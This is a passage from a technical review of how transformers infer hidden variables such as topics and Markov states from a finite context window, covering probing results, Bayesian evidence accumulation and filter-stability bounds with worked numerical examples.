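S(x) = sum over c of [p(c | y) − p(c | y0)] × log p(c | x, y)

By Bayes' rule, log p(c | x, y) equals log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(y | x). The last of these terms is the same for every c, and it drops out because the weights in the brackets add up to zero. The middle term yields a number that doesn't depend on the context. This leaves

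S(x) = (sum over c of [p(c | y) − p(c | y0)] × log p(c | x)) + constant

The sum on the right is the log-posterior term, which the activation should encode according to the theorem. If S(x) goes to zero for all the contexts in question, so do the differences in the log-posterior term between those contexts. The algebra holds for any number of latent values, as long as none has probability zero.

So both the term and the remainder vanish, and the approximation is good in absolute terms. How good it is in relative terms depends on the source. Take two-topic sources in which a has probability 0.5 + TV/2 under topic 1 and 0.5 − TV/2 under topic 2, and let TV shrink as the log-odds grow:

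| Posterior log-odds | TV | Log-posterior term | True logit | Remainder as share of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 90% |
| 40 | 0.000625 | 0.025 | 0.00125 | 95% |

This sequence meets all the limiting conditions of the theorem. In this source |log ε| nearly equals the log-odds, so TV × |log ε| is close to the log-posterior term. The coverage condition's δ is about four times TV, so it also goes to zero. Yet the remainder cancels a growing share of the log-posterior term, because the true logit can't exceed about 2 × TV while the term keeps growing relative to TV. The formula worked well for moderate log-odds in the source with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, even though TV is 0.98 there and the coverage condition fails badly.

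Hong proves that you can multiply all activations by any invertible matrix and undo this in the output weights without changing any prediction. The absolute size of an activation, or of an error in it, therefore has no fixed meaning, and only the relative size matters for a linear probe.

Liu and colleagues checked the remainder empirically in two ways. First, they estimated TV × |log ε| from their concept classifiers and found a maximum of 0.086. The product is small partly because their proxy for ε, 0.747, is far from zero. If ε were 0.01 and the largest TV were still 0.294, the product would be about 1.35.

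The accuracy of linear classifiers isn't sensitive to the remainder, so the second check is wrong to treat high accuracy as a sign that the remainder is small. In the first table above, the remainder removes half of the log-posterior term at log-odds of 4, but the logit is still positive exactly when topic 1 is likelier, so a classifier that uses only the logit's sign always picks the likelier topic.

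### What a good prediction has to preserve

If the activation is linear in neither form of the posterior, one can still ask whether it contains the posterior at all. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, approach this through predictive sufficient statistics, which they identify in three cases:

| Source | Summary that suffices for prediction |
|---|---|
| Independent draws from a distribution with unknown parameters | A sufficient statistic for the parameters, such as the sample mean and variance |
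| Tokens produced by a hidden state that changes | The posterior over the next state |
| Independent draws from one of a finite list of distributions | The posterior over the list |

To test whether trained networks hold these summaries, three-layer transformers were trained on artificial sequences, and probes were fitted to their 128-coordinate activation vectors. For posteriors over states or lists, the probe was a linear layer followed by a softmax, so it fits a posterior whose logarithm is linear in the activation, up to normalisation.

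In the hidden-state experiment, with four states and 64 possible tokens, the probe decoded the posterior over the next state with 90.8% accuracy and a squared error of 0.011. It did less well on the updated posterior over the state that produced the latest token, with 86.5% accuracy and a squared error of 0.066. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network encodes the quantities needed for prediction rather than related ones.

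The probe may also explain part of the difference. Multiplying the posterior over the current state by the matrix of transition probabilities gives the posterior over the next state. For randomly drawn matrices like theirs, this step is almost always reversible, so the two posteriors contain the same information. But the step is linear in probabilities, not in their logarithms, so a softmax probe that fits one posterior exactly would generally fit the other only roughly.

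For the finite list, they drew points from one of 784 rectangles on a grid and asked the probe for the posterior over rectangles:

| Grid | Points seen | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spacing | 20 | 87.3% |
| Equal spacing | 50 | 99.5% |
| Unequal spacing | 20 | 66.0% |
| Unequal spacing | 50 | 88.5% |

The lower scores are mostly due to losses in the network or the probe, rather than to contexts that are too short to identify the rectangle. The best guess from a context is the smallest grid rectangle that contains all the points, which is wrong only if at least one of the outermost strips of the true rectangle contains no point. Averaged over all 784 rectangles, this guess is right about 98% of the time after 20 points on the equal grid, and more than 90% of the time on the unequal one. The linear layer may well contribute to the loss, since it has to produce 784 probabilities from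 128 coordinates.

In the experiments with unknown parameters, the probes recovered the sample mean and variance of normally distributed data, including data from a different range than in training. From the activation at the tenth token, the probe recovered that token perfectly but the previous nine only roughly, so the networks had not simply stored the input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the paper, extend the work to large language models and natural text, where the probes recover the topic mixture that latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical topic model, infers from a document. Because this mixture is inferred from the document's words, the probes test whether the model encodes a similar inference rather than the true mixture.

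### When two beliefs share one activation

A summary can be sufficient for prediction without being necessary, but Zhang and colleagues argue that for independent draws it is also necessary. Their proposition is that any activation that gives perfect next-token predictions is a sufficient statistic, and so determines the posterior over the parameters. The proof uses the known equivalence between sufficiency for parameters and sufficiency for prediction. However, that equivalence concerns predictions of the whole future, and an activation can predict the next token perfectly without determining the posterior.

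Consider three equally likely topics and a vocabulary of three words:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Topic 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Topic 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The context "c c" carries no evidence about the topic, so each topic keeps its probability of one third. The context "a b" has probability 0.12 under topics 1 and 2 and 0.16 under topic 3, so the posterior becomes 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. After either context, the next word is a with probability 0.4, b with 0.4 and c with 0.2. The two contexts therefore have identical logits and, under the diversity condition, identical final activations. No probe on the final layer, linear or otherwise, can distinguish the two posteriors.

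The difference does matter one word later. If the next word is a, the probability of another a is 0.467 after "c c a" and 0.460 after "a b a". A transformer can predict the later word correctly without carrying everything forward in the final activation, because it processes the earlier tokens again or reuses what it computed for them. Hong also notes that sufficiency for several tokens is a stronger requirement than sufficiency for one.

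If an encoder merges histories that do call for different next-token predictions, it pays a price, and Hong gives a formula for it. The lowest achievable loss rises by

average KL( p(next | full history) ‖ p̄(next | encoding) )

where p̄ is the average of the full-history predictions over all histories that share the encoding. No later processing can undo this, because the output layer can't separate what the encoder has merged.

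Hong applies the formula to a context window, which merges all histories that end in the same tokens. In the two-topic source, the full history of a very long document practically determines the topic, so the predictor gives the word "a" a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. If the window contains only the word "a", the best prediction is 0.52. The two predictions diverge by about 0.028 bits per word on average. The window leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the topic, out of a possible 1, so it loses nearly all the information about the latent while barely worsening the prediction.

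For a window, this is the loss derived from the discarded past in the first section. Hong's formula is more general because it also covers a trained network that merges contexts even when they differ within its window.

### Layers before the last

Liu and colleagues' theorem covers only the last layer. They acknowledge that other researchers have found linear representations in intermediate layers that weaken or change before the output. This is expected if only the last layer has to turn beliefs into logits.

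Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied such layers in small transformers. In one experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the latent is which die it is. For every die they computed a task vector, the average activation after a long sequence from that die minus the average over all dice. They then tested whether activations after shorter sequences follow the formula

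activation ≈ average + (sum over dice k of weight k × task vector k) + vector for the latest token

with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. The formula fitted well at most layers and positions, and the weights closely followed the true posterior. In these layers the activation is thus linear in the posterior itself, not in its logarithm.

In a second experiment, the latent was one of three Markov chains, in which the next token depends on the latest one. The fit broke down in the last two layers, where it explained 60% and 52% of the variance. The softmax can explain this, because the next-token probabilities depend on the combination of chain and latest token, and the final logits therefore can't be a sum of one part for the chain and another for the token. This interaction made up at most 2% of the variance that the chain and the latest token explained in the first three layers,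 but 51% in the last layer.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the weights inside the network with random ones. The outputs moved towards the predictions for the new mixture, and in the Markov experiment the divergence from those predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. The network therefore uses these weights to predict.

For a pretrained model, the evidence is more tentative. One experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a growing list of statements by one of three personas and measured the weight of each persona at an early layer. The weight of the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. Nobody knows the true posterior for such text, so we can't tell whether 0.95 is the right degree of confidence.

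A regression probe should therefore target posterior probabilities in the middle layers of these small transformers, and log-odds in an output layer whose tokens nearly identify the latent variable.

### Logits over many continuations

A difference in belief that barely changes the next-token prediction can change later predictions a lot. Suppose one document from the first two-topic source contains ten more a's than b's, and another contains twenty more. The logits for the next word are 0.391 and 0.405. If both documents continue with ten b's, the first has equal numbers of a's and b's, so its logit falls to zero, while the second's falls only to 0.391.

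Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, collected such responses in matrices with one row for each of up to 10,000 text fragments, called histories. Each column pairs another fragment, called a future, with a possible next token. An entry is the model's logit for that token after the history followed by the future. A row therefore records how one history affects predictions after many futures.

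If such a matrix has rank d, each history can be described by d numbers, and every entry in its row is a weighted sum of those numbers. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes this as a basis of d histories whose rows combine to give all the others. The softmax formula implies a low rank for next-token logits alone, because the activation has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens. It does not imply a low rank across many continuations.

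Golowich and colleagues found that real models come close to having low rank. The singular values, which measure how much each successive dimension contributes, fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to 1/i^α. For the language model OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536, and for most other models it was also slightly above 0.5. The sum of the squared singular values converges only if α exceeds 0.5, so above this threshold a fixed rank achieves a given accuracy however large the matrix grows, while below it the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix. An untrained model had an α of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training, and it appeared early in that process.

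Linearly related histories were still largely related in the same way after Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens among the futures to produce nonsense. This suggests that the relationships are properties of the histories and don't depend on a particular choice of continuations.

A matrix that is "close to low rank" can still need more than a handful of dimensions to approximate well. If the power law with α = 0.536 continued indefinitely, the best rank-500 approximation would still miss about 60% of the sum of squares in an infinite matrix. The approximation is much better for the matrices that the researchers could compute.

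A simple latent variable doesn't guarantee logits of low rank either. In the two-topic source, the probabilities of whole continuations form a matrix of rank two, because each row is a mixture of one row for topic 1 and one for topic 2. The logits are logarithms of ratios of such mixtures, and no finite rank reproduces them exactly for documents of every length. Golowich and colleagues prove that logits of exactly low rank correspond to a different kind of source, in which each token multiplies a hidden vector by a matrix and the logits are linear in that vector. Bayes' rule also updates an unnormalised posterior by matrix multiplication, but the probabilities, not the logits, are linear in that posterior. The low rank of real models' logits therefore shows that a history affects later predictions through a limited number of linear summaries, but these need not be posterior probabilities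 or sit in any one activation vector.

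## Latents that stay fixed through a document

An article's topic and author usually stay the same throughout, so every word is evidence about the same unknown values. The window length needed to infer them depends mostly on how much the text differs from one possible value to another, and on whether the possible values form a short list or a continuous range.

### Evidence adds up word by word

Suppose that the words are independent of one another once the topic is given. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio per word, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

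log-odds of topic 1 = log prior odds + sum over words x in the window of log[p(x | topic 1) / p(x | topic 2)]

In the two-topic source, each a adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, to the log-odds, and each b subtracts the same amount. The coin that chose the topic was fair, so the prior term is zero and the log-odds are 0.405 times the surplus of a's over b's. The sum leaves out any words outside the window.

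If the document is about topic 1, each word adds an average of 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081 to the log-odds of topic 1, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two word distributions. A single word moves the log-odds up or down by 0.405, five times the average gain, so chance dominates at first. The expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of words, while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number, and the two are equal after 24 words.

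The best guess is topic 1 if the window has more a's than b's, and topic 2 if it has fewer. The binomial distribution gives its accuracy:

| Words in the window | Accuracy of the best guess | H(topic given window), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.51 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.08 |

The window lengths are odd numbers because a second word doesn't improve the guess. The second word either agrees with the first or cancels it, so accuracy stays at 0.6, although average uncertainty falls a little.

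For long windows the error falls exponentially. Chernoff's theorem, as stated in *Applications of Information Theory* (2016), gives the rate as the divergence from a certain intermediate distribution to either of the two candidates. In this source, the intermediate distribution gives a and b equal probability, and the rate is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) = 0.020 nats per word

At that rate, another 113 words cut the error to a tenth. *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011) describes this rate as the best that any method of guessing can achieve in the long run.

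The Chernoff rate is a quarter of the 0.081 nats that an average word contributes, because wrong guesses come mainly from unusual documents. A typical document of 101 words on topic 1 has about 20 more a's than b's, so topic 2 has a probability of about 0.0003. The average error at that length is 0.021, about seventy times larger, mostly because of the few documents in which a's and b's are almost equally common. A window long enough to identify the topic of a typical document can therefore be much too short to identify the topic of nearly every document. For this source, informational sufficiency, or near-zero entropy, is a reasonable approximation at 101 words but a poor one at 25.

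### Choosing among many known topics

Cagnetta and Christensen work out what happens with more topics in their random topic model. They draw the word distributions of D topics uniformly at random from all possible distributions over a vocabulary of K words, and then keep them fixed. Each document has one topic, with all topics equally likely, and consists of T independent draws from that topic's distribution. For a predictor that knows the D distributions, the exact posterior is

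p(topic z | window) = (product over words a of p(a | z)^count(a)) / (sum over all topics y of the same product for y)

Only the word counts matter, as in the two-topic source.

Random topics are much easier to tell apart than topics 1 and 2. The average divergence between two random topics is 1 − 1/K nats per token for a vocabulary of K words. With 64 words this is 0.98, about twelve times the divergence between topics 1 and 2, so each token divides the odds of a typical wrong topic by about 2.7. There are D − 1 wrong topics, so the right one begins to stand out after about log(D − 1) tokens. This takes 3.4 tokens for 32 topics and 9.0 for 8,192, an increase of fewer than six tokens for 256 times as many topics.

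This estimate is heuristic, as Cagnetta and Christensen acknowledge, because it takes all the wrong topics to be about equally far from the right one. What they prove is that uncertainty about the topic raises the prediction loss by at most

(D − 1) × ρ^t

after t tokens. Here ρ is the Bhattacharyya coefficient of the two most similar topics: multiply the two probabilities of each word, take the square root, and add up the results. It equals 1 only if the topics are identical. In the two-topic source, ρ is 0.980, and −log ρ is exactly the Chernoff rate of 0.020. With many random topics, some pairs will be similar by chance, and a window needs longest to separate those. The same would hold for two authors with nearly the same style, however easily a short passage told either of them from everybody else.

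### When the topic is new

Now suppose that a document has a topic outside the list. The predictor knows how topics arise but has to estimate the word distribution itself, which has K − 1 free probabilities. If every distribution was equally likely beforehand, the Bayes-optimal prediction is the add-one rule:

p(next word is a | window) = (count of a + 1) / (t + K)

Once t is much larger than K, the loss is about (K − 1)/(2t) higher than that of an oracle given the topic. This follows the standard estimation result that the excess is half the number of unknown parameters divided by the number of observations. Doubling the window halves the excess, whereas for a known topic it falls exponentially.

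For 64 words and a window of 128 tokens, the approximation gives 0.25 nats, and the exact value is 0.15. Guessing all words with equal probability would give a loss about 0.42 nats higher than knowing the topic. So after 128 tokens, more than a third of the possible improvement is still missing.

### What transformers learn, and from how much data

Cagnetta and Christensen trained single-block transformers on such documents and compared their loss at each position with that of the two optimal predictors. With 32 topics in the training data, the loss on new documents about those topics matched that of the predictor that is given the list of topics. On topics absent from training, the same network did worse than uniform guessing. Bayesian inference over a list that lacks the right topic would be expected to fail this way, because the posterior still concentrates on some topic in the list.

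With 8,192 topics, the loss followed the add-one rule on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. A predictor that knew the 8,192 distributions could typically have recognised a familiar topic from a small part of the 128-token window, but the network had not learned the topics well enough to use that evidence.

How much training data this takes follows from counting parameters. For an ideal learner with N training documents of T tokens each, the average excess loss over the predictor that knows the topics is, to leading order,

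D × (K − 1) / (2 × N × T)

The numerator is the number of free probabilities in the D topics. With a vocabulary of 64 words and documents of 128 tokens, the learner needs about 800 documents to bring the excess down to 0.01 nats for 32 topics, but about 200,000 for 8,192 topics. When there are many topics, the add-one rule takes much less data to learn. It is a linear function of the word counts, up to normalisation, with about K² coefficients, so the amount of data it requires doesn't depend on the number of topics.

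If there are many topics, a network therefore first treats every document as new. With more data it begins to use the known topics, and its loss on unfamiliar ones rises again. In the experiments, the learning curves for different K and D nearly coincided when plotted against NT/(DK), the number of training tokens per parameter, and the excess fell in inverse proportion to that number, as predicted. Cagnetta and Christensen tuned the network's width, learning rate and batch size separately for each setting, so the results show the best such a network can do.

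### Estimating proportions

Most documents mix several topics. Suppose each word of a document comes from topic 1 with probability w and from topic 2 otherwise, and the latent is now w, the share of topic 1. The word a then has probability 0.4 + 0.2w. We can estimate w by subtracting 0.4 from the frequency of a in the window and dividing by 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 magnifies the sampling error fivefold, so the estimate of w has a standard error of about 2.5/√t for t words.

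With 101 words, the standard error is 0.25, which is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1, although the same number of words was enough to choose between two pure topics with 98% accuracy. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 takes 10,000 words, and each further halving takes four times as many. The same limit caps the R-squared of a regression probe for w.

Bing, Bunea and colleagues (2021), in *Likelihood estimation of sparse topic distributions in topic models*, prove that this slow rate is unavoidable. Even if the word distributions of all topics are known, the smallest worst-case error in a document's proportions is of order √(s/t), where s is the number of topics in the document. Their upper bound also contains a factor that grows as the topics become more alike. For the two-topic source, this factor equals 5, the same magnification as above. If the topics are sufficiently distinct,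 the maximum likelihood estimate will very probably give a share of exactly zero to absent topics, so it can rule out topics well before it gives accurate shares for the others.

Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, review results showing that when the topics themselves are unknown, the best rate for estimating topic proportions still depends on the length of each document and not on the number of documents. A larger corpus improves the estimate of each topic, but every additional document has its own proportions to estimate.

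Latents with more freedom can be slower still. In the model of Kong and colleagues, each document has its own context function, which shifts the next-word probabilities depending on the last r words. Their bound on a transformer's excess loss includes a term of order

t^(−2β / (2β + (m − 1) × r))

up to logarithmic factors, where m is the dimension of the space in which the model places words by meaning, and β, at most 1, measures how smooth the context function is. With β = 1, m = 11 and r = 2, the exponent is −1/11, so a document ten times as long lowers this term by only 19%. The number of training documents doesn't appear in it. This is an upper bound, and Kong and colleagues conjecture that transformers do better when the data lie in a space of lower dimension.

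### Prompts that do not look like training text

So far, we have assumed that the predictor's model of the text is correct. Xie and colleagues asked in 2021 whether the posterior still concentrates on the right concept when the model is wrong. In their theory, a concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a source whose hidden state changes at random and emits a token at each step. A prompt joins n independent examples of k tokens each, all from the same concept, such as "Albert Einstein was German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". The jump from a nationality to another person's name is improbable in an ordinary biography. It may be more probable under a wrong concept than under the right one, and then every such jump is evidence for the wrong concept.

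Their distinguishability condition compares this misleading evidence with the useful kind. For every wrong concept, it requires that

(sum over the k tokens of an example of KL_j) > start error + delimiter error

KL_j is the average divergence between the true distribution of the j-th token and the distribution that the wrong concept predicts. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the unusual start of an example and from the delimiter, the token that separates examples. If the condition holds, the log-odds against every wrong concept grow without limit as n increases, and the most likely prediction becomes the optimal one.

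Both sides of the condition refer to a single example, so if it fails, adding more examples won't satisfy it, but using longer ones can. If each token contributes 0.5 nats and the error terms total 2 nats, three-token examples fail the condition and five-token examples meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the error terms describe the worst case. When it fails, the confusable concepts must make similar predictions, and for concepts that vary continuously, Xie and colleagues bound the extra prediction error by a term that falls roughly as 1/k. The prediction can therefore be nearly right even when the concept remains uncertain.

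They tested this on networks trained on documents from five concepts, with up to 64 examples per prompt. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It didn't rise for concepts outside the training family, and Cagnetta and Christensen's transformers similarly failed on unfamiliar topics. Two transformers with the same validation loss of 1.33 reached 81% and 85% accuracy, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, reached 96% with a slightly worse loss of 1.35. Loss on ordinary documents therefore didn't determine how well a network inferred the concept from an unusual document.

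### Words that repeat each other's evidence

The sum of log-likelihood ratios assumes that words are independent given the topic. If they aren't, each ratio has to use the probability of a word given the topic and all earlier words, and a word that is predictable from the earlier ones adds little evidence. In the extreme case where a source prints every word twice, a window of 202 words holds the same evidence as 101 independent words. A predictor that treated the copies as independent would pick the same topic, but its log-odds would be twice as large as they should be.

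Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculate such a discount for linear regression. Their prompt contains ℓ pairs of an input vector and a noisy output, and the latent is the vector of regression weights that links them. The model has to predict the output for a final input, the query. If the inputs are correlated along the sequence and the query is independent of them, the error equals that of a shorter prompt with independent inputs, whose length is

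effective length = ℓ × (1 + v) / (r + v)

Here v is the noise variance, and r is the sum of a position's squared correlations with all positions, including itself, averaged over positions. If the inputs are independent, r is 1 and correlation doesn't reduce the effective number of examples. If correlations shrink by a factor of e every five positions, r is about 5.1. With v = 0.1, a thousand examples are then worth about 213 independent ones.

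The derivation covers a simplified form of attention without the softmax, in the limit of long prompts and high-dimensional inputs, and requires correlations that are short compared with the prompt. If they extend over a fixed fraction of the prompt, lengthening it may add hardly any independent examples, and the theory can break down. But correlation between the query and the earlier inputs reduced errors, and did so much more for softmax attention than for linear attention. Because the formula concerns regression error, it can't convert a document's word count into a number of independent examples, but the correction has the same direction for any text that repeats itself.

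### Pretrained models and accumulating evidence

Nobody controls the latents in the text that large language models learn from, so researchers test the models on problems with known answers. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models such as Llama-3.1-8B written sequences of biased coin flips and compared the predicted probability of heads with the Bayesian one. With no flips in the prompt, all the models favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias but included no flips, models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, largely regardless of the stated bias. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but some error remained even after a hundred.

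A wrong prior does little harm when the latent is fixed, because it contributes a constant that growing evidence outweighs. A second departure, discounting old flips, would be more serious. The best fit to the predictions had each new flip multiply the weight of all earlier ones by a factor γ slightly below 1. The weights then add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, a predictor would never have more than 20 flips' worth of evidence, and its estimate of a fixed bias would stop improving however long the window. But in the sequences used for this comparison, the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through. Discounting old flips is sensible when the latent may change, so the result doesn't show that the models would discount as much for a coin that stayed the same.

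*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) also allows the effective amount of evidence to differ from the number of examples in the prompt. It describes a model's performance using a posterior over possible tasks, and multiplies the number of examples by a fitted efficiency coefficient because examples differ in length and in how informative they are.

More recent models can do better when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of proteins with random properties, which models could not have seen in training, and asked models to infer a hidden class from a series of measurements. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Models that reasoned first could compute the exact posterior in the simpler version of the task and stayed consistent over ten or more observations. With code execution,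 they also closely approximated posteriors that have no closed form. These posteriors are final answers that the models reached by writing intermediate results into the context window, so they don't show how much of the posterior a single activation vector holds when the model has only read the evidence.

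## Latents that change, and evidence that leaves the window

An article usually keeps its topic, but the position in a chess game changes with every move, and the subject of a conversation drifts. Evidence about a changing latent goes out of date, so a predictor with a finite window often loses little information about the present when the oldest tokens drop out. For the same reason, the predictor may remain uncertain about the latent however much text it processes.

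### One belief update

The standard model of a changing latent is the hidden Markov model from the previous section. The distribution over the next state depends only on the current state, and the distribution over the token emitted next depends only on the new state. The belief state is the posterior over the current state given the tokens so far.

Suppose that the topic in the two-topic source now switches with probability 0.1 before each word, and that a reader currently gives topic 1 a probability of 0.7. The reader first accounts for a possible switch, which gives topic 1 a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and topic 2 a probability of 0.34. If the next word is a, the reader multiplies these by the probability of a under each topic, which gives 0.66 × 0.6 = 0.396 and 0.34 × 0.4 = 0.136. Dividing both by their sum gives topic 1 a probability of 0.744. If the word is b instead,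 topic 1 ends up with 0.564.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the whole update as one formula:

new belief = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

Here b is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the state moves from i to j and the source emits the token x. The old belief contains all the relevant information from the earlier tokens, so a reader who has it can forget them.

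An endless run of a's would take the probability of topic 1 to 1 if the topic were fixed, but the probability levels off at 0.828 when the topic can switch. The topic may have switched at each step, and one word is too little evidence to rule that out. The same limit applies to topic 2, so even a reader with unlimited history guesses the current topic correctly at most 83% of the time.

A reader can become certain of some states even though they keep changing. Shai and colleagues describe a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Any three consecutive tokens reveal the position in this cycle, and from then on the reader always knows the state, because it moves in a fixed order. If the moves are random and the tokens are noisy, the reader becomes uncertain again at every step.

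### Restarting inside the window

A predictor that receives only the last M tokens can't compute the belief that the dropped tokens would have produced. It instead starts from a fixed prior, such as the long-run frequencies of the states, and applies the usual updates to the tokens in the window. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) defines a windowed belief this way for systems in which an agent's actions also affect the hidden state.

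A predictor with the full history enters the window with a different belief from one that sees only the window, but both then process the same tokens. Filter stability is the property that the two beliefs converge. In the switching source, updating on a word adds the same log-likelihood ratio to both log-odds, so their difference doesn't change. Each prediction step then shrinks the difference by at least 20%. The full-history belief always lies between 0.172 and 0.828, so a predictor that starts at one half is at most 1.57 away in log-odds. After 17 words, the two probabilities differ by less than 0.01.

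Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, prove a general bound. The expected total variation distance between the next-token predictions from the window and from the full history is at most

α^⌊M/N⌋, with α = (1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(Q))

N is the number of past states that influence the next one, which is 1 in an ordinary hidden Markov model, and the brackets mean rounding down. T describes how the state changes, and Q describes how it emits tokens. The Dobrushin coefficient δ measures how little the starting state matters. The overlap between two states is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of their two probabilities, and δ is the smallest overlap between any pair of states. It is 1 if every state gives the same probabilities, and 0 if at least one pair of states has no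 outcome in common.

The two factors in α bound the two parts of the update. The prediction step multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most 1 − δ(T). Conditioning on a token can then increase that distance, on average by a factor of at most 2 − δ(Q). When N exceeds 1, Akman and colleagues group the states into non-overlapping blocks of N and treat each block as a single state, so a window of M tokens holds only ⌊M/N⌋ complete updates, and the coefficients are computed for the blocks. Overlapping blocks would make δ(T) zero, because two blocks that differ in the states they carry into the next block cannot have the same successor.

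The bound is useful only if α is below 1. The second factor never exceeds 2, so δ(T) > 1/2 is enough, however informative the tokens are. If α is 0.5, seven tokens guarantee a distance of at most 0.01 for N = 1, and 21 tokens do so for N = 3. In the switching source, δ(T) is 0.2 and δ(Q) is 0.8, so α is 0.96 and the bound requires 113 words, although 17 are enough by the direct argument.

Oddly, informative tokens make this bound worse, because they lower δ(Q), which raises α. *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (2019), the source of the underlying theorem, gives an example with Gaussian noise. As δ(T) falls from 0.48 to 0.05, the observations' ratio of standard deviation to mean must rise from 0.6 to 20 to keep α below 1. The theorem covers the case in which the old prior stops mattering because the state changes. Evidence can also outweigh a wrong prior, as happens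 with a fixed topic, but δ(T) is then 0 and the bound gives no guarantee.

Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, require tokens to be informative enough that any two beliefs about the state lead to token distributions that differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. A window of order γ^(−4) × log(d/ε) then keeps the expected prediction error below ε, where d is the rank of the transition probabilities. In the two-topic source γ is 0.2, so γ^(−4) is 625, and this bound is also very loose. Akman and colleagues also prove, without giving a rate, that the error goes to zero if the different hidden states produce linearly independent distributions of token sequences. This result covers a state that moves round a fixed cycle and emits noisy tokens, for which α is at least 1.

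A model also needs more data to use a longer window well. The full error bound of Akman and colleagues includes a term that grows with the number of possible windows, which is 59,049 for three symbols and ten positions. The dependence can be weaker for other problems. For transformers that predict the outputs of random regression functions, *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error from finite training data by a term that grows only with the square root of the window length.

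### Matching the full history without knowing the state

All these bounds compare the windowed predictor with one that has the full history. They don't compare either of them with the true state. The difference is easy to see in variants of the two-topic source:

| Source | α | Window for a belief within 0.01 of the full-history belief | Best guess of the topic with unlimited history |
|---|---|---|---|
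| New random topic for every word | 0 | 1 word | 60% correct |
| Topic switches with probability 0.1 | 0.96 | 17 words | at most 83% correct |
| Fixed topic | 1.2 | about 150 words on average | 100% correct |
| Topic switches with probability 0.1, words 99% reliable | 1.58 | 3 words | at least 99% correct |

The topic estimate is least accurate when α is smallest. If every word has a fresh topic, earlier words carry no information about the current one, so a predictor loses nothing by dropping them but still can't estimate the topic well. In the source with 99% reliable words, the bound is useless, yet the latest word alone nearly identifies the topic. In the terms of the first section, filter stability makes the truncation loss small but does not limit the uncertainty that remains with the full history.

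Akman and colleagues tested the role of α by training tiny two-layer transformers on sources with three states and three symbols. They combined six values of δ(T) with six of δ(Q) and averaged three runs for each combination. The average test loss was 1.26 nats where both coefficients were high, and therefore α was low, and 2.84 nats where both were low. But the lowest loss came from the source with both coefficients at zero and α at 2, where the state follows a fixed cycle and every symbol identifies it.

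These experiments are weak evidence for the theorem. A predictor that ignores its input and gives all three symbols the same probability has a loss of log 3, or 1.10 nats, and the networks did worse than that on average even in the favourable region. The researchers also measured the total loss, which includes the randomness of the source, rather than the gap in loss between predicting from the window and predicting from the full history, and they didn't vary the window's length in this comparison.

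### Small average errors

Sharan and colleagues need no condition on how the state moves. Their bound of I/ℓ on the average excess loss, for a window of ℓ tokens, depends only on the information I that past and future share. If the source's statistics don't change over time, the proof is short. Let e(w) be the excess loss of the best predictor with a window of w tokens, compared with one that has the entire past. The chain rule for mutual information gives

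I(past ; next ℓ tokens) = e(0) + e(1) + … + e(ℓ − 1)

A reader who starts with no history and reads the next ℓ tokens has a window of j tokens after reading j of them. At that point, e(j) is the information that the older past would add about the next token. The sum of the ℓ terms e(0) through e(ℓ−1) can't exceed I. The terms never increase, because the best achievable loss never rises with a longer window, as *Effective Context in Transformers* (2026) notes. The last term, e(ℓ−1), is therefore at most I/ℓ, and so is e(ℓ).

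Sharan and colleagues' intuition is that if a windowed predictor does badly on a token that the past would have helped to predict, the token reveals something about that past. Since I limits how much there is to reveal, there can't be many such failures within one window.

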